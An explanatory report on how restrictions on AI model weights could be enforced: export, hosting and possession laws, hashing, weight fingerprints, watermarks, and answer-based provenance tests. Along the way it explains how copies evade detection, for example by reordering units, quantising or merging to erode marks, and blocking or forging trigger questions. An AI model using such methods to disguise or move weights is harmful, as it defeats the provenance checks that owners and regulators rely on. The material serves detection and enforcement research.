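# Technical enforcement of restrictions on AI model weights and the detection of unauthorised copies

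## What restrictions on model weights forbid and what enforcement must detect

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learned during training. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses those numbers, they determine what the model does. Weights are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone with the files and suitable hardware can copy, change and run the model, and the company that trained it may never find out. Since 2025 the governments of the United States, Britain and China have written or drafted rules about who may hold certain models or send them abroad. Such rules have little effect unless someone can detect or prevent breaches. Engineers have proposed doing this by recognising models, searching for copies, and making chips report or restrict what they run. The laws so far forbid rather different things, so what these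 methods must detect depends on which law is being enforced.

### What people do with weights

A language model, the kind behind a chatbot, takes in text and calculates what should come next. Before training its output is close to meaningless. Training passes enormous amounts of text through the model and nudges the numbers, over and over, towards better predictions. This is the expensive part. Architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) points out, so the weights are what a thief would want. (The Bureau is the arm of the US Commerce Department that controls exports.)

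Running a model means loading its weights into a computer's memory and using them to compute an answer to a question, which does not change the weights. Most people do this remotely, without access to the weights, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A model is closed if the company offers it only in this way, and open-weight if the company posts the weights for anyone to download.

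Anyone who has the files can also continue training the model on new examples, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Further training can teach the model legal drafting or a new language, or remove the refusals that the developer trained in. This produces a derivative, a model that keeps most of the original's abilities although many or all of its weights have changed slightly. Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one set, also produces derivatives.

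Quantisation, another way of making a derivative, stores each weight with fewer bits. The model loses some precision and takes up much less room. Since a byte is eight bits, the size of the file follows from simple arithmetic:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

"Parameters" here means the individual weights. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 gigabytes (GB). At 16 bits, a common format for unquantised models, the same model takes 16 GB. A model with one trillion parameters takes 500 GB at 4 bits and 1,000 GB, or one terabyte (TB), at 8 bits. Real files are a little larger because quantised formats also store numbers for converting the weights back, and running the model requires additional working memory. But this estimate is good enough to show who can store and run a model. A 4 GB model fits on a memory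 stick and runs on a decent laptop. A 500 GB model still fits on a cheap disk, but it needs a server to run at a useful speed.

Distillation is a problem for any law about weights because it may transfer much of a model's ability without copying any of its weights. Someone sends an existing model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains a new model on them. The new model can have a different size and architecture.

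### Export controls

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first American control aimed at model weights. It added an entry, 4E091, to the US list of controlled exports, covering the parameters of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. Sending them to any country required a licence, with an exception for companies based in eighteen allied countries and territories.

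The notes to the entry exempted weights that were already published. They also exempted derivatives of published models, unless the further training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. The entry did not restrict access through APIs. Another note exempted any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best published model. A strong open release would therefore have raised the threshold for every developer and removed comparable closed models from the control.

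The Bureau's control also covered distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the operations used to generate that data counted towards the threshold. If the other model was closed, the operations used to train it counted as well. A small model distilled from a very large closed one could therefore fall under the control without anyone copying the larger model's weights.

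Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026, that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule and that it remained legally in effect. Commentators nonetheless often describe the rule as rescinded.

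A month after that decision, on 12 June 2026, Commerce tried a broader restriction in a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about its two most advanced systems, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the models to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter followed a warning from a US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could reach their hacking abilities. The letter treated a foreigner's use of the models over the internet as an export. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce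 the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

On 26 June Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it dropped the requirement altogether, so a licence was "no longer required" for either model (letter quoted in Cyber Security News, 2026).

Whether a model's answer can be an export is still disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives Commerce's best argument, which is that if a rival can rebuild the model's abilities from enough of its answers (distillation), giving access comes close to handing over the model. The essay finds this weak because, under the Bureau's own rules, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The rules also exclude compiled software from their definition of a release to foreigners inside the country, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer its source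 code. Mayer Brown adds that three advisory opinions the Bureau issued between 2009 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access. The bill would hardly be necessary if the Bureau already had that power. The 2025 rule and the 2026 letter require very different enforcement, because an investigator would have looked for files crossing a border under the rule but had to establish the user's nationality under the letter.

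On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their export catalogue with 40 new entries, 23 of them on AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper, the draft would prohibit the export of core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government affairs or critical information infrastructure. Other entries would be restricted, which means exportable under conditions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through an API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get a simplified licence. These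 two provisions suggest that a Chinese company could leave its existing open models online but would need permission to release a new one that contained listed technology. The list is still a draft, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes that advance registration for some transfers has applied since the day of publication.

### Hosting and procurement

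Export controls restrict whoever sends a model abroad. A country worried about models coming in has to restrict people within its own borders, most obviously the companies that store models or run them for customers. A hosting restriction would bar these companies from offering a given model. A procurement restriction would bar public bodies, and perhaps their contractors, from buying services built on it.

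Kimi K3 made this a public debate in the United States. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the model in mid-July 2026 and set 27 July for the release of its weights. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) reported that, with 2.8 trillion parameters, it would be the largest open-weight model available. By the size formula, it needs 1.4 TB even at 4 bits. Independent rankings put it close to the best closed American models. Moonshot's own service could not meet demand and stopped taking new subscribers within three days, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were released, other companies could host the model instead, and an American ban would have to apply to those companies.

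The official reaction began before the weights appeared. As Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of US models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". Dean Ball of OpenAI, who does not favour open weights himself, did not think distillation could explain how well K3 performed. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

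Of Bessent's two measures, the Entity List limits what others may send to a listed company without a licence, such as chips, but doesn't restrict a file that an American firm has already downloaded. Sanctions can also forbid dealings with the company, depending on their terms. Neither measure is a hosting ban as such. Uren opposes an outright ban because American firms have good uses for these models. A hosting ban would also leave private copies in place.

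### Possession

The British law goes furthest because it criminalises possession of the file. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts section 46A into the Sexual Offences Act 2003. This section forbids making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, which is wide enough to cover a set of weights or a website that runs them. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. A person has a defence if they received the thing unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.

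Offenders further train ordinary image models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the resulting models. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* mentions a web page with links to models built on the likenesses of 128 named victims. The images were already illegal, but the models were not. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", and the statute supports this to an extent, because a general-purpose image model is not "made or adapted" for the forbidden use even if someone later misuses it.

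The offence had not taken effect by late August, when the official legislation site still marked section 72 of the Act as prospective. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, explains that the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 and that only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June.

### Four acts, four traces

Under the headings of export, hosting and possession lie four things a person can do with weights. Each leaves evidence of its own kind.

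Anyone who holds a model stores its weights in a file, which sends out no signal and can't be seen from outside the machine. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner of stolen weights still has them. The file is durable evidence, but an investigator needs access to the disk to find it.

Passing a model on involves a transfer that enforcement can try to detect, often over a network between the sender and the receiver. At one gigabit per second, a 4 GB model takes about half a minute to send and a 500 GB model takes more than an hour. A model can also be carried by courier on a disk, without using a network.

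While a model runs, its weights occupy memory, the processors work and the machine draws power. After it stops, there may be little evidence of the run beyond any logs the operator chose to keep.

A model offered to others produces answers, which are the only trace that outsiders routinely see. Customers can read them without access to the machine running the model. But the answers don't contain the weights, and the seller may present the model under another name. A firm that runs a model only for its own staff need not show its answers to anyone.

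The restrictions cover the four acts unevenly:

| Restriction | Holding | Passing on | Running | Offering to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 (unenforced) | Free at home; security conditions for some storage abroad | Licence to send abroad | Free | Free through an API |
| US directive, June 2026 (withdrawn) | Free | Licence for any foreign recipient | Free in itself | Licence for any foreign user |
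| UK offence (not in force in August 2026) | Crime | Crime | Older law already forbids making the images | Crime, since a "thing" includes a service |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Free at home | Prohibited or restricted if the recipient is abroad | Covered if the model is deployed overseas | Free through an API |

### Who would have to be watched

A technique that works on one kind of offender can be useless against another.

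A cloud company rents out computers in large data centres. It has an address, staff who must answer to courts, and billing records for every customer. If a government tells it to stop offering a model, it will most likely stop. Enforcement is harder when a customer rents a bare machine and loads whatever he likes onto it, because the company may not know what is there. Under the British Act, an internet service provider that stores a user's files commits no offence as long as it does not know that they include a forbidden model. Once it learns of the model, it must promptly remove it or block access. Somebody else therefore has to tell the provider that the model is there.

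An ordinary firm may run a model on its own hardware for reasons unrelated to evasion. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems. Safety guardrails hampered the closed American models it tried, because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. So it ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. It went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without having to send sensitive data outside the company. A firm like this would probably obey a clear ban, because it has contracts, auditors and employees who might report a violation. If it chose not to, it could keep its use of the model entirely internal.

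The size formula largely determines which models a private person can store and run. Image models and small language models fit on home computers, and private people have no auditor or compliance department. A hobbyist can store Kimi K3, at 1.4 TB, but will struggle to run it. A possession offence aimed at small models therefore has very many potential targets, each keeping files at home, while the few people who could run the largest models mostly need someone else's data centre.

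A foreign state has its own data centres and courts, and no reason to let American or British inspectors in. It can also forbid its companies to cooperate. An export control can only work on the supplier, before the file leaves. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". The US government cannot search the offices of a foreign company such as Moonshot, but it can threaten the company's supply of chips and its business abroad.

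### The fact that makes a model unlawful

Even an investigator who has the file may not know whether it is forbidden, because the legal tests mostly depend on the model's history. For the 10²⁶ threshold, the worked example in the Bureau's rule assumes that training takes six operations per parameter for each item of training data, so a model with one trillion parameters crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion items, which for a language model are short pieces of text. The same model trained on half as much data stays below the threshold, but its file is exactly the same size. The weights do not contain the number of operations. They also do not contain, in any form that someone could simply read off, the sensitivity of the training data, which the Chinese prohibition depends on, or the purpose of the further training, which the British offence depends on.

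In practice, the easiest way to settle such questions is to show that the file is a copy or derivative of a model whose history is already known from the developer's records or an earlier case. An exact copy can be identified by comparing files. Identifying a derivative requires proving that one set of weights came from another, even though the two may have no values in common. Enforcing the 2025 rule would also have required establishing how much further training had taken place, because its exemption for derivatives depended on that amount.

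## Identifying a model from its weight files

An investigator can identify an unaltered copy of a developer's weight file in minutes by checking that its hash matches the original's. Further training, quantisation or deliberate disguise changes the hash, so the investigator then has to compare the weights themselves.

### Hashes

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same code, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different one. A regulator could therefore publish the codes of restricted files without publishing the files, and a hosting company could check its disks against the list. The chance that an unrelated file has a given code is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, which is effectively zero, so a match is very strong evidence of an exact copy.

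A failed hash match is very weak evidence that a model is not a copy. Quantising a model, converting it to another file format or training it for even one more step changes its hash, and people do all of these for ordinary reasons. Someone can also change the hash on purpose without changing the model's behaviour, as a tiny network shows.

The network has two hidden units, A and B, which are small calculating elements between the input and the output. A multiplies the input x by 2, B multiplies it by −1, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The network's output is 3 × A + 5 × B. For x = 4, A gives 8 and B gives 0, so the network's output is 24. For x = −4, A gives 0 and B gives 4, so it is 20. The file stores the weights in the order 2, −1, 3, 5. We then swap the two units, and each keeps its outgoing weight. As a stand-in for a real hash, we multiply each number in the file by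 its position and add up the results.

| | Weights in the file | Output for x = 4 | Output for x = −4 | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1, 3, 5 | 24 | 20 | 29 |
| Units swapped | −1, 2, 5, 3 | 24 | 20 | 30 |

Reordering the units in a network's layers, along with their weights, changes the weight file's hash but not what the network computes. Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, has 14,336 such units in each of its feed-forward layers. The number of ways to order the units in one layer has more than 53,000 digits, so no list of hashes could cover them all. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge Threats, Defenses, and Open Research Challenges*, give the general rule, which also allows rescaling for some kinds of unit. They want to reshuffle a model inside a device to frustrate thieves, and they note that simple integrity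 checks then fail because the hash keeps changing.

### Testing for shared descent

The next step is to line up the two files and measure how similar their numbers are, usually with cosine similarity. This score is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It is still necessary to decide how high the score must be to justify an accusation.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for whether two models share an origin. Before training begins, a developer fills a model's weights with random numbers. Training changes these numbers, but *SeedPrints* found that traces of them persist through all stages of training. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject, is that the two models were trained from independent random starts. The test gives a p-value, the probability of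 seeing at least this much resemblance if the null hypothesis is true.

The simplest version calculates the p-value by shuffling the hidden units in a layer, whose order results from random initialisation. The investigator makes 99 copies of the known model with the units in new random orders, then measures how similar the suspect is to each copy and to the original. If the two models are independent, the original is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. A derivative normally keeps its parent's order, so the original ranks first.

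p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) ÷ (number of shuffled copies + 1)

With 99 copies, p can't fall below 0.01, and a much smaller value would take an impractical number of copies. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a statistic that needs none. Each hidden unit has its own row of weights. The test pairs every row in one model with a row in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and then checks whether unit 1 went with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on. The Spearman rank correlation expresses the result:

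r = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. If four units all pair with their counterparts, every d is 0 and r is 1. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared distances add up to 10 and r = 1 − 60 ÷ 60 = 0. For independent models every pairing is equally likely, so the test can convert r into a p-value using how often chance alone produces each value of r. It does this for each layer and combines the results.

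Zhu and colleagues applied these tests to 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which makes 210 pairs. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs. With the pairing statistic, related pairs gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer's number format. One derivative was Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (short pieces of text), or 37.5 percent of the original amount. As a control, the researchers trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The test did not identify either as a copy of the other.

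Such tiny p-values matter when an investigator checks many files, because a cut-off of 0.01 would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million unrelated files. A cut-off of 10⁻²⁰ would flag almost none of them and would still have caught every related pair in this experiment.

The p-value is valid whatever the suspect's maker did, so nobody can rig this test to produce a false accusation. It is easy to evade, though, because reordering the units destroys the pattern it measures. Zhu and colleagues built a second test to withstand reordering. In most current language models, each hidden unit in these layers has two rows of weights, and the layer multiplies their results together. Anyone who moves one row must apparently move the other as well, or the model stops working. The second test pairs the units of the two models twice, once for each kind of row, and checks whether the two pairings agree.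 Reordering changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. The researchers can't prove that the output of this test is an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 independent pairs of models and was almost zero for every related pair. The test still worked when they replaced a layer with a wider one trained from scratch, which they tried separately for each of a model's 32 layers. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make a smaller model.

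Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, get p-values from a different part of the model, the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token. They calculate the rotation that best lines up one model's table with the other's. Between unrelated models this rotation is random. Between related ones it lies close to "leave everything where it is", or to a simple reordering of the columns if someone has shuffled them. Where n is the number of columns and c measures how close the rotation comes to the best reordering, the p-value is at most roughly

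p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n!, the number of possible orders, corrects for trying every one. For related models, c grows in proportion to n, so p becomes extremely small.

One experiment replaced the entire embedding table of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a new one trained for a different vocabulary. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the test did not detect the model's origin. After 3.3 billion, it did, with a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰, because training with the other layers, which still came from the original, had brought the new table back to the old arrangement. Adding random noise to the table didn't hide the origin either. When the noise was as large as the weights, the models scored close to guessing on a multiple-choice exam, but the match was still above 99 percent of its maximum.

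Both tests treat models as related if their training began from the same random numbers, even if no trained weights were copied. Zhang and Goldstein confirmed this with four small models, made from two random starts and two sets of training data. Only the pairs with the same random start matched. Two teams that run the same public training code with the same default settings could therefore produce models that match, even if neither team copied the other.

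### How well fingerprints hold up

Most other fingerprints produce a similarity score without a p-value, so someone has to choose a cut-off. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them at a fixed cut-off of 0.5. The comparison used 56 language models from seven families, including further-trained, merged and quantised versions. These gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs (84 and 588 for PCS, which cannot read the quantised files).

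| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, position by position | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that reordering leaves alone | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal activity at one layer | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Shifts of attention between nearly identical prompts | 100% | 71.4% |
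| TrFP | How strongly each layer changes the model's internal state | 100% | 0% |

REEF would have flagged every unrelated model in the set as a copy. Like CREF and AttnDiff, it uses the intermediate numbers that a model computes while processing a text. Tang and colleagues found two causes for the false matches. First, the standard measure of similarity is unreliable when there are few texts and many numbers for each text. It scored two sets of random numbers at 0.976, which fell to 0.001 when the formula was corrected. Second, models trained on similar text learn to represent it in similar ways, so seven unrelated models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 after the correction.

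*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families. Tang and colleagues, however, measured averages of 0.99 for related pairs and 0.75 for unrelated pairs. A higher cut-off would have improved AttnDiff's results in their comparison, but an investigator has to fix the cut-off before knowing whether the models are related. A method whose scores for unrelated models vary this much between laboratories is hard to defend in court.

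The best performer, TrFP, is Tang and colleagues' own method, so it needs the same outside check. It runs 200 texts through the model and records how strongly each layer changes the internal state. The fingerprint takes about 0.14 megabytes for a trillion-parameter model, so a developer could deposit it with a regulator without handing over the weights. The texts have to stay secret, because an attacker could set the score to any value on texts he chose himself. An attacker who knew the method but not the owner's texts could not push the score below the cut-off. This secrecy is a problem in a trial, where the defence will want to see the texts.

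Similarity scores depend heavily on how a model was altered. For Llemma, plain comparison of weights (PCS) gave 0.51, ICS gave 0.02, far below the cut-off, and TrFP gave 0.9995. Pruning, which removes units or whole layers to make a model smaller, lowered PCS to between 0.02 and 0.03, while TrFP stayed at 0.88 or higher. TrFP averaged 0.88 after quantisation and 0.81 after merging.

Methods that read only the weights can also work well. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first undoes any reordering and then compares the parts of the weights that control attention. It made no errors on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, including models with up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, and a comparison took under 30 seconds on one graphics card. The six categories of alteration it tested did not include quantisation or merging. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral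 Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested quantised models. It summarises each model in eight numbers that describe how its weights spread their effect over many directions. Versions with 4 and 8 bits per weight scored 0.93 and 0.91 against the original, and the highest score among 14 unrelated pairs was 0.23.

Samples this small can't establish that a test's false positive rate is low enough for enforcement. A test that wrongly flagged 3 percent of unrelated pairs would still have about a one in fifteen chance of making no mistakes on 90 of them. The p-value tests have an advantage because their error rate follows from a mathematical argument, though that argument depends on assumptions.

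Merging can also dilute a model until its fingerprint disappears. *SELF* (2025) identified 97.9 percent of related models at a false positive rate of 1 percent, on a benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages. It and the other methods in the comparison all missed a model into which a very small share of TinyLlama had been merged.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text-only language models. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that fingerprints designed for text-only models are much worse at identifying models that also take in images. The British offence is aimed mainly at image generators, which none of these experiments covered.

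### Watermarks in the weights

A developer who expects theft can put a mark into the weights before anyone else gets them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, do this so that a device can refuse to run unmarked models, but the same kind of mark could identify a stolen file. The developer chooses a signature of n bits, a set of secret inputs and a secret matrix, which is a table of numbers that turns a layer's output into n values. Then the developer adjusts the layer to make the following quantity as small as possible:

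|W × M′(a) − B| + α × ‖M′ − M‖²

B is the signature, a is the secret input, W is the matrix, M is the original layer and M′ is the marked one. The first term pulls the n values towards the bits of the signature. The second penalises changes to the weights to preserve the model's quality, and α sets the balance between the two terms. To extract the mark, the developer feeds in the secret inputs, multiplies the layer's output by the matrix, rounds each value to 0 or 1 and counts how many bits agree with the signature.

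If each bit read from an unmarked model is like a fair coin toss, all n bits will match the signature with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For 32 bits that is about one in 4.3 billion. An altered copy may have lost a few bits, so an investigator might accept some errors, but the chance of a false match rises quickly with each error allowed. With four errors allowed out of 32, it is about one in 104,000. A longer signature lowers the chance again, if the model has room for one. The calculation holds only if the developer fixed the secret matrix before the dispute began. Someone free to pick the matrix afterwards can find one that produces almost any signature from almost any model, so the developer would need to deposit it with a third party in advance.

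A signature shared by all copies of a model identifies its developer. Oesch and colleagues explain that a different signature in each copy can also show who leaked it, although people who hold several copies could compare them to look for the mark. Signatures don't help identify a model already released without one. A foreign developer has little reason to mark its models for American investigators, and people who make abuse models will certainly not do so. Signatures are best suited to cases of theft from a company that wants to cooperate.

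The weak point of these marks is durability. Most recent tests are of a related kind of mark, in which the developer trains the weights so that the model's text carries a statistical pattern that a detector can find. In *MarkTune* (2025), a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent caught 96.4 percent of marked text from the untouched model, 83.8 percent after pruning, 75.4 percent after 8-bit quantisation and 58.4 percent after merging. The text remained about as good after these changes, so an ordinary user could weaken the mark without noticing.

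Further training can damage a mark unevenly. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes marks that stay strong in general text but fade when the model follows instructions, which is how most people use it. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that earlier studies had merged marked models only with their unmarked originals. It also tests merges with several other models and over several rounds, and concludes that merging with the original is a good stand-in for the worst case. Someone determined to remove a mark can often weaken it badly. Fingerprints generally last longer, probably because they rely on structure that runs through the whole model, whereas a watermark is a small addition that isn't needed for the model to work.

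### When a derivative becomes a new model

Even if tests prove that a suspect file descends from a restricted model, it may no longer count as that model in law if its owner has since trained it for months. The American rule of 2025 measured this by the computation used in further training, and for derivatives of published models its limit was never lower than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Llemma's extra training, equal to 37.5 percent of the original training, took about 3 × 10²² operations at six per parameter per token, or about 1/800 of that limit. The same percentage of extra training would have put a model first trained with 10²⁶ operations over the limit.

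A fingerprint cannot measure how much further training a model has had. TrFP gave a score of 0.9995 to Llemma and 0.9996 to a version of Llama 2 trained on just 5 million extra tokens. The similarity found by comparing weights directly falls as training continues, but it falls further when someone merely reorders the units, which requires no training. The amount of further training has to be learned from records or from the owner.

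The tests also don't show which model was derived from which. Zhu and colleagues' test can't distinguish a parent and its derivative from two derivatives of a common ancestor, and Zhang and Goldstein report the same limitation in their method. If a company builds a restricted model from a public one, every other derivative of that public model will match it, including those whose makers never saw the restricted weights. To show that a model came from the restricted version, an investigator would have to look for something that only that version could have passed on.

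This problem is acute for the British offence, because a little further training is enough to turn a lawful image model into an illegal one. Nearly everything in the illegal file comes from the lawful original, so a test for shared descent would match thousands of harmless derivatives just as readily. A conventional file hash may be more useful here, at least for finding unaltered copies of files the police already know about.

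Distillation causes the opposite difficulty. A distilled model that starts from its own random weights is independent under the null hypothesis, however much it learned from the restricted model's answers. A weight test is therefore correct to clear it, even though the American rule would have counted some distilled models as controlled.

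## Identifying a model from its answers

A company can run a restricted model on its own servers and sell access to it under another name. An investigator then has no weight files to compare, but can open an account and send questions. If the model's weights are public, or its developer is willing to help, the investigator can put the same questions to a reference copy and see whether the answers match. The comparison is difficult because a model often answers the same question differently when asked again, and unrelated models often give the same answer.

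### Comparing a service with a reference copy

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks among the likely ones at random, so a fair comparison needs many answers from each side. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The null hypothesis is that the service runs exactly the reference model. The test measures the similarity of two answers to the same question by counting the positions where they have the same token. It then calculates

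distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

Suppose two answers from the reference copy share 20 tokens on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the reference copy and one from the service also share 20 on average, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 20) = 0. If they share only 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. Chance alone can change the distance slightly, so the investigator repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the reference copy and records the distance between them. The p-value is the share of these distances that are at least as large as the distance measured between the reference copy and the service.

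Gao and colleagues tested for altered or substituted models by asking models to continue 25 short excerpts from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers to each. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the test detected quantised or watermarked versions of five models in a median of 77.4 percent of trials. It also detected further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code. It detected every swap for an entirely different model, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The answers of 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

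This test suits a customer who wants to know whether a seller delivers the advertised model. It is much less useful for detecting a disguised copy of a restricted model, because a slightly altered copy fails the test just as an unrelated model does. A pass is some evidence that the service runs the reference model, but the test misses too many real differences for a pass to be proof.

Another method, LLMmap, sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match to its answers in a database of known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used it on "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models in countries where the official services are unavailable. They found 17 such resellers, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models from each of three. Of these 24 offerings, 11 matched a model other than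 the advertised one. The models that two of the resellers sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from China.

To measure the error rates, the researchers set up six services, three that ran the model they claimed to run and three that secretly ran a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the former in 3 percent of trials and missed the substitutes in 5 percent. The two-sample test had a false alarm rate of 4.67 percent and missed 18.67 percent of substitutes. These services ran unaltered models already in LLMmap's database, which are easier to identify. An operator can also change the model behind a service at any time, so a result holds only for the period of the test.

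### Trigger questions

A developer can make a model identifiable by training it to give a planted answer to a secret question. If the answer is a random ten-digit number, an unrelated model would guess it about once in ten billion attempts, so a single correct reply is close to conclusive evidence that a model is a copy.

The main weakness of this method is that the planted questions and answers must stay secret. Each use reveals the question to the service's operator, who can then block it. Anyone who learns both the question and the answer can train an unrelated model to repeat them and so frame its owner. The developer therefore needs a stock of questions, deposited in advance like the secret matrix of a watermark. The planted answers also have to survive further training and pruning, as Oesch and colleagues point out, and must not implicate innocent users. Like watermarks, they do not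 help with models already in circulation.

For those models, an investigator who has the weights can run a computer search for odd strings of text that draw a chosen answer from the model and few others. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) lists several such methods, including TRAP and ProFLingo. They don't require the developer's cooperation, so they would work on a foreign open-weight model. But the model may stop giving the chosen answer once it has been modified. *Stemma* tested a related method, LLMPrint, which found only 7.1 percent of related pairs of models at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The paper was promoting a rival method, so someone else should repeat the comparison.

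### Agreement between models

Provenance tests check whether a suspect model agrees with the restricted one more often than unrelated models do. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give each model the beginnings of sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and record only the next token. The agreement rate is the share of prompts for which two models produce the same token. The investigator also measures the suspect's agreement with control models, which should resemble the restricted model in purpose and ability but cannot be ancestors of the suspect.

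In one of their collections, pairs of separately trained models agreed on an average of 33 percent of 1,000 prompts, and the closest pair agreed on 64 percent. Suppose a suspect agrees with the restricted model on 70 percent of 1,000 prompts, with the closest of ten controls on 64 percent and with the other nine on 33 percent. For each control, the investigator calculates

z = (a − b) ÷ √(2 × m × (1 − m) ÷ T)

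Here a is the agreement with the restricted model, b the agreement with the control, m the average of the two and T the number of prompts. For the closest control, m is 0.67, the square root is 0.021 and z is 0.06 ÷ 0.021, or about 2.85. If the true rates were equal, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.002. For the other nine controls, z is about 16.5 and the probability is below 10⁻⁶⁰.

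Making ten comparisons raises the risk of a false positive, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 10, the next below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. All ten pass here, so the test classifies the suspect as a derivative. With only 300 prompts, the same agreement rates would give a p-value of 0.059 for the closest control, and the test would not classify the suspect as a derivative. With 3,000 prompts, that p-value would be about 4 in 10 million.

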